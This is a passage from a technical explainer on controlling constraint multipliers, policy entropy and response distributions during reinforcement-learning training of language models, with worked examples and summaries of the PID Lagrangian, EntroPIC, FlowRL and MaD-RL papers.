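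The multiplier now falls by an extra $\beta$ for every unit that the level rises. Apart from a constant set by the starting point, this is the same as adding $\beta$ times the present miss to the sum of past misses, so it combines proportional and integral control. The equation for the level becomes

$$x'' + (a+\beta)x' + \alpha(x-1) = 0.$$

The new term adds damping and leaves the resting point at 1. With $\beta = 1.2$, the damping ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and the overshoot falls from 73% to about 5%.

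That figure applies when the multiplier starts at 0. Many implementations instead start the sum of past misses at 0, so the proportional term makes the multiplier start at 1.2. The level then moves toward the target faster at first and overshoots by about 16%.

### Simulated robots in Safety Gym

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applied this idea to reinforcement learning. The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move toward goals and incur costs when they touch hazards. The robots had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit.

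With an ordinary multiplier, the cost overshot its limit or oscillated in most of the environments tested. The multiplier grows as long as the cost is above its limit, so it peaks when the cost has fallen back to the limit, a quarter-cycle after the cost peaked. The cost and the multiplier oscillated with this lag in one task with a four-legged robot.

Their replacement has three terms:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial).$$

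Here $\Delta$ is how far the cost is above the limit, and $I$ is the sum of past values of $\Delta$, kept at zero or above. The derivative term, $\partial$, is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell, and it can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Engineers call this combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative.

On the four-legged robot's task, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. On another task, it reduced most of them to the level of background noise. Stooke and colleagues also added up how far the cost exceeded its limit over each run. The proportional term lowered this total in all four environments where they compared it, for a wide range of integral gains, though it made little difference when $K_I$ was above about 0.1. The derivative term removed the overshoot with or without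 the proportional term, and it slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

A large integral gain also removed the oscillations, although in the spring model a larger $\alpha$ makes the overshoot worse. This is probably because the spring begins far from its target, whereas a robot learning to earn more reward pushes its cost up through the limit. If the spring starts at its target and a constant force pushes it away, quadrupling $\alpha$ roughly halves the first swing. In Safety Gym, though, the large gain made the multiplier jump between extremes in response to noise, and the robots earned less reward.

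The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. When Stooke and colleagues made rewards ten times larger, the controller behaved as though they had divided its gains by ten. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, the training curves became nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that the multiplier still oscillated under PID control in their Safety Gym experiments. When the limit is tight and the untrained policy is unsafe, the first misses are large and the sum of past misses grows quickly. They replaced the sum with a weighted average that gives old misses less and less weight. But under their equation, the average settles at the present miss once the cost stops changing, so the multiplier is again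 proportional to the miss and the steady offset returns.

### Why momentum makes the swings worse

Neural-network training often uses momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Momentum speeds up ordinary training, but Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) proved in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that, when used to update a multiplier, it does roughly the opposite of what a proportional term does.

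In the standard form, with step size $\alpha$ and momentum $\beta$, a multiplier with momentum is equivalent to a controller with integral gain $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ and proportional gain

$$-\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

applied to a running average of the misses. For positive momentum the proportional gain is negative, which takes friction away. At $\beta = 0.9$, it is $-90\alpha$.

Suppose the miss has just shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1. An ordinary multiplier with a step size of 1 rises by 0.1. With momentum of 0.9 and a previous update of 0.3, it rises by 0.37, although the level is already approaching the target. The update that Sohrabi and colleagues propose is

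$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t + \kappa_i e_t + \kappa_p(\bar e_t - \bar e_{t-1}),$$

where $e_t$ is the miss and $\bar e_t$ a running average of it. If both gains are 1 and there is no averaging, the multiplier changes by $0.1 + (0.1-0.3) = -0.1$. It starts to come down before the level arrives.

One test of the new update used an image classifier that had to switch off channels until each layer used at most 30% of its channels. Using fewer lowers accuracy, so the right level is close to 30%. An ordinary multiplier left layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and positive momentum left them between 2 and 26 points below. With the new update, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it. Test accuracy was 86.2% with the new update, 84.1% with the ordinary multiplier and 82.5% with positive momentum.

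Resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint holds is a simpler fix that also worked fairly well, with an accuracy of 85.3%. But it can't maintain an equality constraint, which needs a nonzero multiplier at the target. It also fails when noise makes the constraint look satisfied for a moment.

Noise is a problem for the proportional term too, because the term reacts to every change in the measurement. In an experiment on fairness between demographic groups, the multipliers were unstable until Sohrabi and colleagues averaged the misses heavily. A proportional gain that is too large can also leave the level short of the target at the end of training, as happened in some of the image-classifier runs.

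### When only the average converges

If the objective supplies no friction at all, ordinary updates never settle. Let $u$ be the level's distance from the target and $v$ the multiplier's distance from its correct value, and update both at once:

$$u \leftarrow u + 0.1\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - 0.1\,u.$$

Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$. After 100 updates, the pair is 1.64 times as far from the solution as it was at the start. But it has been circling the solution, so the average of the points it passed through is about a quarter as far away as the starting point.

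*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses the general form of this example to explain why many theorems about multipliers guarantee convergence only for the average over training. Misses above and below the target cancel in the average, so a proof can bound the average miss even when individual versions of the model keep oscillating.

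The developer releases the last version, though. To get the average behaviour, the developer would have to store many versions and pick one at random for each response. Even then, some responses would come from versions above the target level and others from versions below it.

A KL penalty damps the swings, but not necessarily enough to stop them. In the spring model with $a = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 1$, updating the level and the multiplier at the same time makes the swings grow if the steps are larger than 0.2. Li and colleagues note that the penalty gives the problem a single best policy for any fixed multiplier, yet the standard updates still lack a general convergence guarantee for the last policy they produce. Training a neural network's weights, instead of choosing response probabilities directly, makes the theory harder.

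*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with optimistic updates, which anticipate the next gradient by assuming that its latest change will continue. If the current gradient is $g_t$ and the previous one was $g_{t-1}$, the update uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. In the example above, this brings the pair to 0.61 times its starting distance after 100 updates, instead of 1.64 times. Sohrabi and colleagues point out that, for the multiplier alone, the optimistic update is the same as proportional-integral control with equal gains.

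*ReLOAD* proves that the last policy converges for step sizes below one half. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which is much simpler than the weights of a language model. *ReLOAD* also shows that knowing the correct multiplier in advance does not guarantee hitting the target. At that multiplier, the constraint and the main reward can cancel exactly, so policies that miss the target can get the same total reward as the one that hits it.

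Li and colleagues extend the optimistic approach to language models. They prove that the last version of the policy converges to the best policy when training can choose response probabilities directly. For a neural network, they prove only that it ends near the best policy, within a distance that depends on estimation error and the network's limits. Training can therefore stop oscillating while some offset from the best policy remains.

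### Entropy as a target level

Researchers have studied target levels in current language-model training most closely for policy entropy. For one token, the entropy is $-\sum p\log p$, where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and $p$ is each one's probability. A model that picks between two tokens with probabilities of 98% and 2% has an entropy of about 0.1, using natural logarithms.

When entropy is very low, the sampled responses to a prompt are almost identical, so comparing them provides little training signal. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that, under a simplified model of the policy, the size of the training gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, so learning stops as entropy approaches zero. When entropy is very high, the text becomes noisy and can fill up with repeated reasoning.

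The idea of a target entropy comes from robotics. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards a robot for keeping its actions varied as well as for succeeding. A later version adjusts the weight on this bonus automatically, like a Lagrange multiplier, so that average entropy stays at or above a target. By convention, the target is minus the number of action dimensions, such as −6 for a robot with six joints. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions.)

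That convention gives no usable number for a language model, and the bonus also works less well. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, whereas a robot has a limited range of movements. Almost all of those tokens are wrong at any given point, so raising entropy across the whole vocabulary mostly makes wrong tokens more likely. With a fixed bonus, entropy in one of Shen's runs was stable for about 200 steps and then fluctuated wildly.

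Shen's alternative measures entropy only over the more likely tokens and keeps it in a band, from 0.15 to 0.24 in one experiment. Each update changes the weight on the entropy bonus by 0.002 times the distance outside the band. The weight must stay between 0.0006 and 0.009 so that a large swing in entropy can't push it too far. If entropy stays 0.05 below the band, the weight takes 70 updates to rise from its starting value of 0.002 to the maximum. In one comparison, the adjustable weight gave about the same test scores as a fixed one but prevented entropy and response length from growing out of control.

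Other methods differ in how they set the target and whether they correct entropy in both directions. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) derives the target from the model's entropy at the first training step, because initial entropy varies widely between models and datasets. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a rule that applies the bonus only when entropy is below a threshold. This rule can stop entropy from collapsing but can't lower it when it is too high.

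Any of these controllers has to counteract a steady drift in entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already likely and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. A model that starts out good at a task is rewarded mostly for its likely choices, so its entropy tends to fall.

Rounding errors can add to the drift. Common training algorithms limit how much one update can change a token's probability, often to about 20% in either direction. Petrenko and colleagues found that a widely used 16-bit number format makes the measured ratio of new to old probability too high on average. Increases therefore reach their limit too early and decreases too late, which makes it harder for unlikely tokens to gain probability and lowers entropy. Fixing such numerical problems was enough to set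 a new best score on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate simulated apps.

### EntroPIC

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, apply proportional-integral control to entropy directly. Their method doesn't use an entropy bonus. It changes how strongly training responds to good and bad samples, because reinforcing good responses tends to lower entropy and discouraging bad ones tends to raise it. Good samples get a weight of $1+\alpha$ and bad ones $1-\alpha$, with

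$$\alpha_t = K_p(H_t - H^*) + K_i\sum_{k<t}(H_k - H^*),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$ and $H^*$ is the target. (This $\alpha$ is the controller's output, not a step size.) The default settings are $K_p = 1$, $K_i = 0.01$ and a target of 0.1. If entropy has been at 0.05 for the last 20 steps and is still there, the present miss contributes −0.05 and the past misses −0.01. Good samples then get a weight of 0.94 and bad ones 1.06, which pushes entropy back up.

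The controller changes the weights only for tokens that the model gives a probability above 95%, because Yang and colleagues found that these tokens affect entropy most. Keeping the other weights unchanged also avoids disturbing rare choices that might be useful.

They also work out when the sum of past misses is necessary. Let $e_k$ be the miss at step $k$, $C$ the strength with which the weights affect entropy, and $D$ any drift that the controller doesn't cause. With proportional control alone,

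$$e_{k+1} = e_k - C K_p e_k + D,$$

which comes to rest at $e = D/(CK_p)$. If $C = 0.1$, $K_p = 1$ and the drift is −0.002 per step, entropy settles at 0.08 instead of 0.1.

The integral term removes this offset. In this example, the sum of past misses settles at −2. Multiplying that sum by the integral gain of 0.01 gives a correction of −0.02, which cancels the drift while entropy stays at the target.

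Yang and colleagues attribute the drift $D$ to off-policy training, in which the model has changed since it wrote the responses it is learning from. They prove that proportional control alone reaches the target in on-policy training, where every update uses fresh responses. But they assume in the proof that entropy stays constant at the target when the controller does nothing. Their own on-policy baseline contradicts this, because its entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps. Petrenko and colleagues also find that on-policy training can lower entropy. Whenever there is such a drift, proportional control leaves an offset from the target in on-policy training too.

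The proof of convergence also allows overshoot along the way. Treating the updates as continuous gives the spring equation again, with a damping ratio of

$$\frac{K_p}{2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{K_i}}.$$

With the default gains and $C = 0.1$, the ratio is 1.6 and entropy shouldn't oscillate. If a lower learning rate reduced $C$ to 0.001, the ratio would be 0.16 and the swings would be large. A developer who changes the learning rate may therefore need to choose new gains.

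In the off-policy experiments, only the full controller kept entropy at the target; the proportional version did not. In the on-policy experiments, entropy rose out of control with three existing methods. AEC, an adaptive bonus that acts only below its threshold, kept entropy above the target but not at it.

The table shows the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six sets of maths problems. The last column shows the share of problems the model solved in at least one of several attempts.

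| Training | Method | Average accuracy | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| On-policy | GRPO, no entropy control | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy | AEC | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy | EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy | GRPO, no entropy control | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, full | 54.7% | 73.2% |

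The proportional version missed the target but still achieved more than half of the full version's accuracy gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from preventing collapse, with accurate control adding a few points. AEC beat EntroPIC on two of the six on-policy tests, by 60.9% to 60.0% on a set of olympiad problems and by 92.5% to 92.4% on MATH.

Yang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 65.4%, compared with 63.7% and 62.1% for two other models built from the same starting point. They caution that the method may add little where entropy is already stable, and that someone still has to choose the target by hand for each model and task.

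### Making entropy oscillate on purpose

Entropy is an unusual target because its level matters more during training than at the end. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with higher entropy throughout training tended to score better, while a difference in only the last steps had little effect. A swing in entropy may therefore be harmless, and some researchers have tried to make use of one.

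*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets entropy oscillate between two thresholds. The lower threshold is fixed at 20% of the starting entropy. The upper threshold begins at the starting entropy and falls steadily until it meets the lower one at the end of training. When entropy drops to the lower threshold, the method loosens the limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens, which makes entropy climb. When entropy passes the upper threshold, the method restores that limit and makes it easier to suppress unlikely tokens.

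Between the thresholds, the method keeps doing what it was already doing, as a thermostat leaves the heater on until the room is warm enough. If entropy starts at 0.5, it can swing between 0.1 and 0.5 at first, and between 0.1 and 0.3 halfway through training. The rule itself causes the oscillation, so tuning the gains would not remove it.

Chen and colleagues compared this with two smoother schedules. One raises entropy and then lowers it, and the other lets it fall, raises it and lowers it again. The table gives simple averages of their scores on six maths benchmarks.

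| Model | GRPO | Rise, then fall | Fall, rise, fall | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 52.6 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 53.9 |

Oscillation beat uncontrolled training on all three models, but it was the best of the three schedules on only one, by half a point, and the worst on Phi-4-14B. Chen and colleagues suggest using it for long runs that might otherwise get stuck, since each rise in entropy gives the model another chance to explore. Their Phi-4 run lasted only 200 steps, so it is little evidence about long runs.

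## Matching a whole distribution of responses

A developer who wants a particular mix of responses has to set a target for each response's share. A target for policy entropy isn't enough, because a model that recommends tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time has the same entropy as one with the shares reversed. An ordinary reward can't express these targets either.

### Why a fixed reward cannot ask for a mix

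Suppose recommending tea earns a reward of $r_T$, recommending coffee earns $r_C$, and the model recommends tea with probability $\pi$. The expected reward is

$$\pi\,r_T + (1-\pi)\,r_C = r_C + \pi\,(r_T - r_C).$$

The expected reward is a straight line in $\pi$. If tea has even a slightly higher reward, the best share of tea is 100%. If the rewards are equal, the line is flat and every mix scores the same. No pair of fixed rewards makes 70% the single best share. Adding more possible responses doesn't help, because the expected reward is still a sum of probabilities times rewards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model that maximises an accurate reward will give that answer every time.

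Giving two answers equal rewards doesn't preserve the mix between them either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the odds between two answers change under idealised training. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the other 10%. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.9. Both right answers then have an advantage of 0.1, but their pushes are 0.06 and 0.03, so the odds shift further toward the more common one even though both earn the same reward.

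Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards. But in their equation, the push toward collapse is zero if every possible answer is equally good, and it weakens as the wrong answers disappear.

### The mix that a KL penalty specifies

A KL penalty bends the straight line, so the best policy can be a mix. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. This requires $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to have the same value for every response $y$. Solving for the policy gives the reweighted reference model mentioned earlier:

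$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalised objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training with a KL penalty therefore already matches a distribution, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, but that distribution may not be one that anybody chose.

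Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The standard formula for fitting a reward model puts A's reward $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$ above B's. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the trained model's odds of giving A are $e^{0.847/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ these odds are 7 to 3, so the model reproduces the preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, and the model gives A 99.98% of the time.

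| Weight $\beta$ | Share of an answer that 51% prefer | Share of an answer that 70% prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | over 99.99% |

According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, training raises the ratio between two preference shares to a power between 10 and 100.

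### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues coined the term "preference collapse" for training that nearly eliminates minority preferences. They trace it to the reference model, and it can happen even at $\beta = 1$. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B but the reference model gives B 90% of the time, the trained model gives A only 21% of the time. If the reference model never gives A, the trained model won't either, however large the finite reward for A.

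In one comparison of random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model often favoured one response almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one. However, these are probabilities of exact wordings. A model can recommend tea half of the time even if each long recommendation is extremely unlikely, because there are so many ways to write one.

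*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) combines the two causes. A small $\beta$ turns modest differences in reward into very large differences in probability. When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model uses one valid proof method 99 times as often as another, and both earn the same reward, ideal training preserves that ratio.

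Their remedy raises the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. For a response $y$ and a more common good response $y_0$ with the same reward, the two end up equally likely if $y$ gets a bonus of

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the rare proof method needs a bonus of 0.46. The same arithmetic works for unequal shares. To make $y$ appear 30% of the time and $y_0$ 70%, the developer would reduce the bonus by $\beta\log(7/3)$. So a fixed reward can encode a mix if training includes a KL penalty and the developer knows how often the reference model gives each kind of response.

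Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself, although removing it would let the majority answer take everything. Their complaint is that one weight does two jobs. The penalty splits into an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which rewards text that the reference model finds likely. With separate weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on these terms, the best policy for two answers gives each a probability proportional to

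$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, even the reference model that gives B 90% of the time ends up giving A 65% of the time, close to the 70% who prefer it. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ somewhere between $\beta$ and 1, because text quality began to fall at higher values.

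Xiao and colleagues first tried dropping the cross-entropy term. In theory, this makes a model match the reward model's preferences exactly. But a model has vastly more meaningless strings to choose from than meaningful ones, and the smaller of their two models stopped writing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. They then kept the ordinary KL penalty for responses that the reference model finds unlikely and used the entropy term alone for the rest. This reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller model, which still left both far from matching those preferences.

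### Stating the averages and solving for the rest

Instead of adjusting rewards until the right mix comes out, a developer can state the desired averages and calculate the distribution that meets them. Khalifa and colleagues did this for the constraints on averages described earlier, such as half of all texts mentioning a woman. Many distributions meet such a requirement, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If $a(x)$ is the original model's probability for text $x$, and $\phi_i(x)$ measures feature $i$, the solution has the form

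$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{\sum_i \lambda_i\phi_i(x)},$$

with one weight $\lambda_i$ per constraint. (A requirement that every text must meet can push its weight toward infinity.) This is the KL-penalised optimum again, with the weighted features in place of $r/\beta$.

In one experiment, the original model was a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, and 7.4% of them were about women. Reaching 50% requires multiplying the odds by 12.5, so $\lambda = \log 12.5 = 2.53$. Every biography of a woman is weighted by the same factor, so the relative frequencies of these biographies don't change. If most of the original model's biographies of women were about actresses, most of the balanced model's would be too.

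The method first finds the weights $\lambda$ without training the language model. It draws a large sample from the original model, weights each text by $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x)}$, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the weighted averages are near their targets. It then trains a new model toward $p$ by sampling texts from a proposal model $q$, initially the original model, and raising the probability of each text in proportion to $p(x)/q(x)$. The model in training replaces $q$ whenever it gets closer to $p$ than $q$ is.

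Dividing by $q(x)$ is essential because otherwise a text would gain extra weight when the model already writes it often. In a test where every text had to be very positive, Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model with the unnormalised target probability as an ordinary reward. The model wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. This is expected from the linearity argument, since one text has the highest reward.

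The table shows the levels before and after training toward $p$. In the last two rows, every biography had to be about a scientist and half had to be about women.

| Requirement | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions together: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
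| Scientists only: science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every level moved toward its target without overshooting, but the increases fell well short. Part of the gap may come from the first stage, which stops when the squared distance from the targets is below 0.01. For a single constraint, that allows a miss of up to 10 percentage points, so the calculated distribution itself might have contained only 40% women. The shortfall for science in the four-profession test is too large to be explained this way. Only 1.5% of the original biographies were about scientists, so the early samples contained few examples to learn from.

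### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so a developer who trains toward a target $q$ has to choose a direction. The forward version is $\sum q\log(q/\pi)$, and the reverse version is $\sum \pi\log(\pi/q)$. Both are zero only when the policy $\pi$ equals the target, so the choice wouldn't matter if training always reached the target.

The choice between forward and reverse KL divergence matters when training falls short of the target distribution. Suppose the target is 70/30 and the policy never gives the minority answer. The forward divergence is infinite, because the policy assigns zero probability to an answer that has 30% probability in the target. The reverse divergence is only $\log(1/0.7) = 0.36$. Forward KL therefore pushes a policy to cover every answer in the target, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on some of them. *CoDMD*, a 2026 paper on video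 generation, proves that if a model can represent only one component of a mixture, minimising reverse KL selects the largest.

Language models can represent mixtures, but not always easily. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can concentrate on one valid answer by learning one likely token at each step. To spread probability over all valid answers in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices at every branching point. When $\beta$ is small and the model cannot match the target exactly, the paper predicts that training will drift toward the easier, collapsed solution.

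*TMPO* (2026) shows that if the forward KL divergence is at most $\delta$, every answer's share is within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its target. A divergence of 0.02 thus limits each miss to 10 percentage points. The same bound holds for reverse KL, although the paper presents it as an advantage of forward KL. The two divergences differ in how they penalize missing rare answers. Dropping an answer with a 1% target adds 0.01 to reverse KL but makes forward KL infinite.

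Forward KL doesn't guarantee coverage of good answers when it is used as the penalty for leaving the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best answer still gets nearly all the probability once its reward lead is large relative to $\beta$. In the 70/30 example with $\beta = 0.1$, its formula gives the majority answer a share of 94.4%, which is lower than 99.98% but still far above 70%.

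### FlowRL and the cost of estimating the target

Training with forward KL requires samples from the target, or weights that correct for sampling from another distribution, while reverse KL requires only samples from the policy, which training already produces. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) chose reverse KL for this reason in *FlowRL*, a method for keeping a reasoning model's solutions varied. Their target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$ with $\beta = 15$, where $\beta$ multiplies the reward instead of dividing it.

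Turning this into probabilities requires the constant $Z$, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute. FlowRL trains a small network to estimate it from the prompt. The basic loss for each sampled response is

$$\big(\log Z + \log\pi(y) - \beta r(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2,$$

which is zero for every response exactly when the policy equals the target.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution, but a KL penalty of weight 1/15 specifies the same target. Their adjustments for long responses make that target much sharper. They standardise rewards within each group, so if half of the answers are right, right and wrong answers are 2 points apart, or 30 after multiplying by $\beta = 15$. They then divide the log-probabilities by the response's length, so at zero loss the log-odds between right and wrong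 answers shift by 30 for each token. This leaves almost no probability for wrong answers, so the variety has to come from right answers, which have equal rewards.

On six maths benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% when trained with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%. FlowRL did worse than PPO and GRPO on the AMC 2023 competition at both model sizes. When a language model rated the variety of solutions, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. None of these tests measured whether different solutions appeared in the intended proportions.

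Sinha and colleagues did check proportions, on a small grid with several equally good destinations. FlowRL and GRPO both collapsed onto one destination. Sinha and colleagues' own method divides each reward by how often that outcome appeared in the sampled group, which cancels the advantage of already being common. Training then settles where each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. For example, if the rewards are 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for coffee, and 80% of the group is tea, each tea response receives 0.875 and each coffee response receives 1.5. At 70% tea, both receive 1. On a two-dimensional grid, this method ended about a tenth as far from the target distribution as FlowRL and GRPO did. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance was only 29% smaller.

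### Rewards that count the sample

When responses fall into a few categories, a developer can set each category's target share directly, without estimating $Z$. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) sample a group of responses to each prompt, count the categories and reward each response according to how its category's sampled share $p$ compares with the target share $q$. They derive a different reward from each measure of divergence, including Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

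| Divergence | Reward | If $q$ = 20%, $p$ = 5% | If $q$ = 20%, $p$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | $q-p$ | +0.15 | −0.40 |
| Forward KL | $q/p-1$ | +3.00 | −0.67 |
| Reverse KL | $\log(q/p)$ | +1.39 | −1.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\frac{p+q}{2p}$ | +0.46 | −0.20 |

The forward-KL reward is Sinha and colleagues' reward with target shares in place of the original rewards, minus a constant. It is most sensitive to rare categories.

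Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. One target was to use each language in 20% of responses. The other excluded two languages, including English in maths and Python in programming, and split responses equally among the other three. The original model almost always used English or Python, so they first trained it on examples in all five languages. Training on correctness alone then upset this balance, moving the model toward Chinese on one set of maths problems, Spanish on another and Python for programming.

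With the distribution rewards, all four versions came close to equal shares. They differed more clearly on the target that excluded some languages. In programming, reverse KL ended with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.006 from the target, compared with 0.095 for the squared difference. The maximum possible divergence is 0.69. Reverse KL fitted best in five of the six combinations of dataset and target.

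In a simpler test, where the model had to name one of five valid options, forward KL was best. Go and colleagues had also found that no divergence was best in every case, though Jensen-Shannon often beat forward KL in their experiments. The usual intuition that forward KL covers the whole distribution while reverse KL collapses onto part of it is therefore not enough to choose between them.

Matching the shares lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Some loss is unavoidable when the target moves a model away from its best programming languages. The experiments can't separate this loss from any caused by worse answers within each language.

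Small samples are another limit. If a category's true share is 20%, its share in a group of 16 responses has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a single group is a poor measure of how far the true share is from its target. A category that has fallen to 2% is missing from 72% of such groups, and training can't reward responses that aren't sampled. In some runs, a requested language fell below 2%. Once every response in a group belongs to one category, they all get the same distribution reward, which cancels out when training subtracts the group's average.

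### Several answers with probabilities in one response

A model can also state the distribution in its response. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give three different answers in one response. The reward counts how many are right. A second version also asks for a confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier score from the reward. For a patient with fever who was coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

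They compared this with sampling three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, a coverage score rose from 0.62 to 0.79, and the model used 43% fewer tokens. Over 30 answers, it named about eight distinct diagnoses instead of four. Accuracy on a single chosen answer fell from 50% to 42% on the medical dataset but rose from 29% to 49% on short programming tasks.

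The stated probabilities were well calibrated on the medical data, with an error of 0.01 for the first answer. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and its confidence. The training rules allowed the three confidences to total less than 100%, which would have been right for questions where all three answers were usually wrong. The model still tended to make them add up to 100%, and training didn't correct this.

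### Opinion shares and balance within one answer

A model that can state a distribution can't necessarily sample from it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that language models are poor random number generators, and that models trained to be helpful assistants are worse than the base models they came from. The multi-answer method trains the stated probabilities, while MaD-RL trains how often each kind of response appears. For political opinions, the two methods affect users very differently.

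Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. Raising the minimum wage gets 55%, education and job training 20%, a universal basic income 15% and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. They suggest that a model should ideally reflect this range instead of almost always giving the most popular answer. If the model matches the shares across samples, about 10 of every 100 people who ask once will be told only that lower taxes on the wealthy are best, and not that most respondents chose something else.

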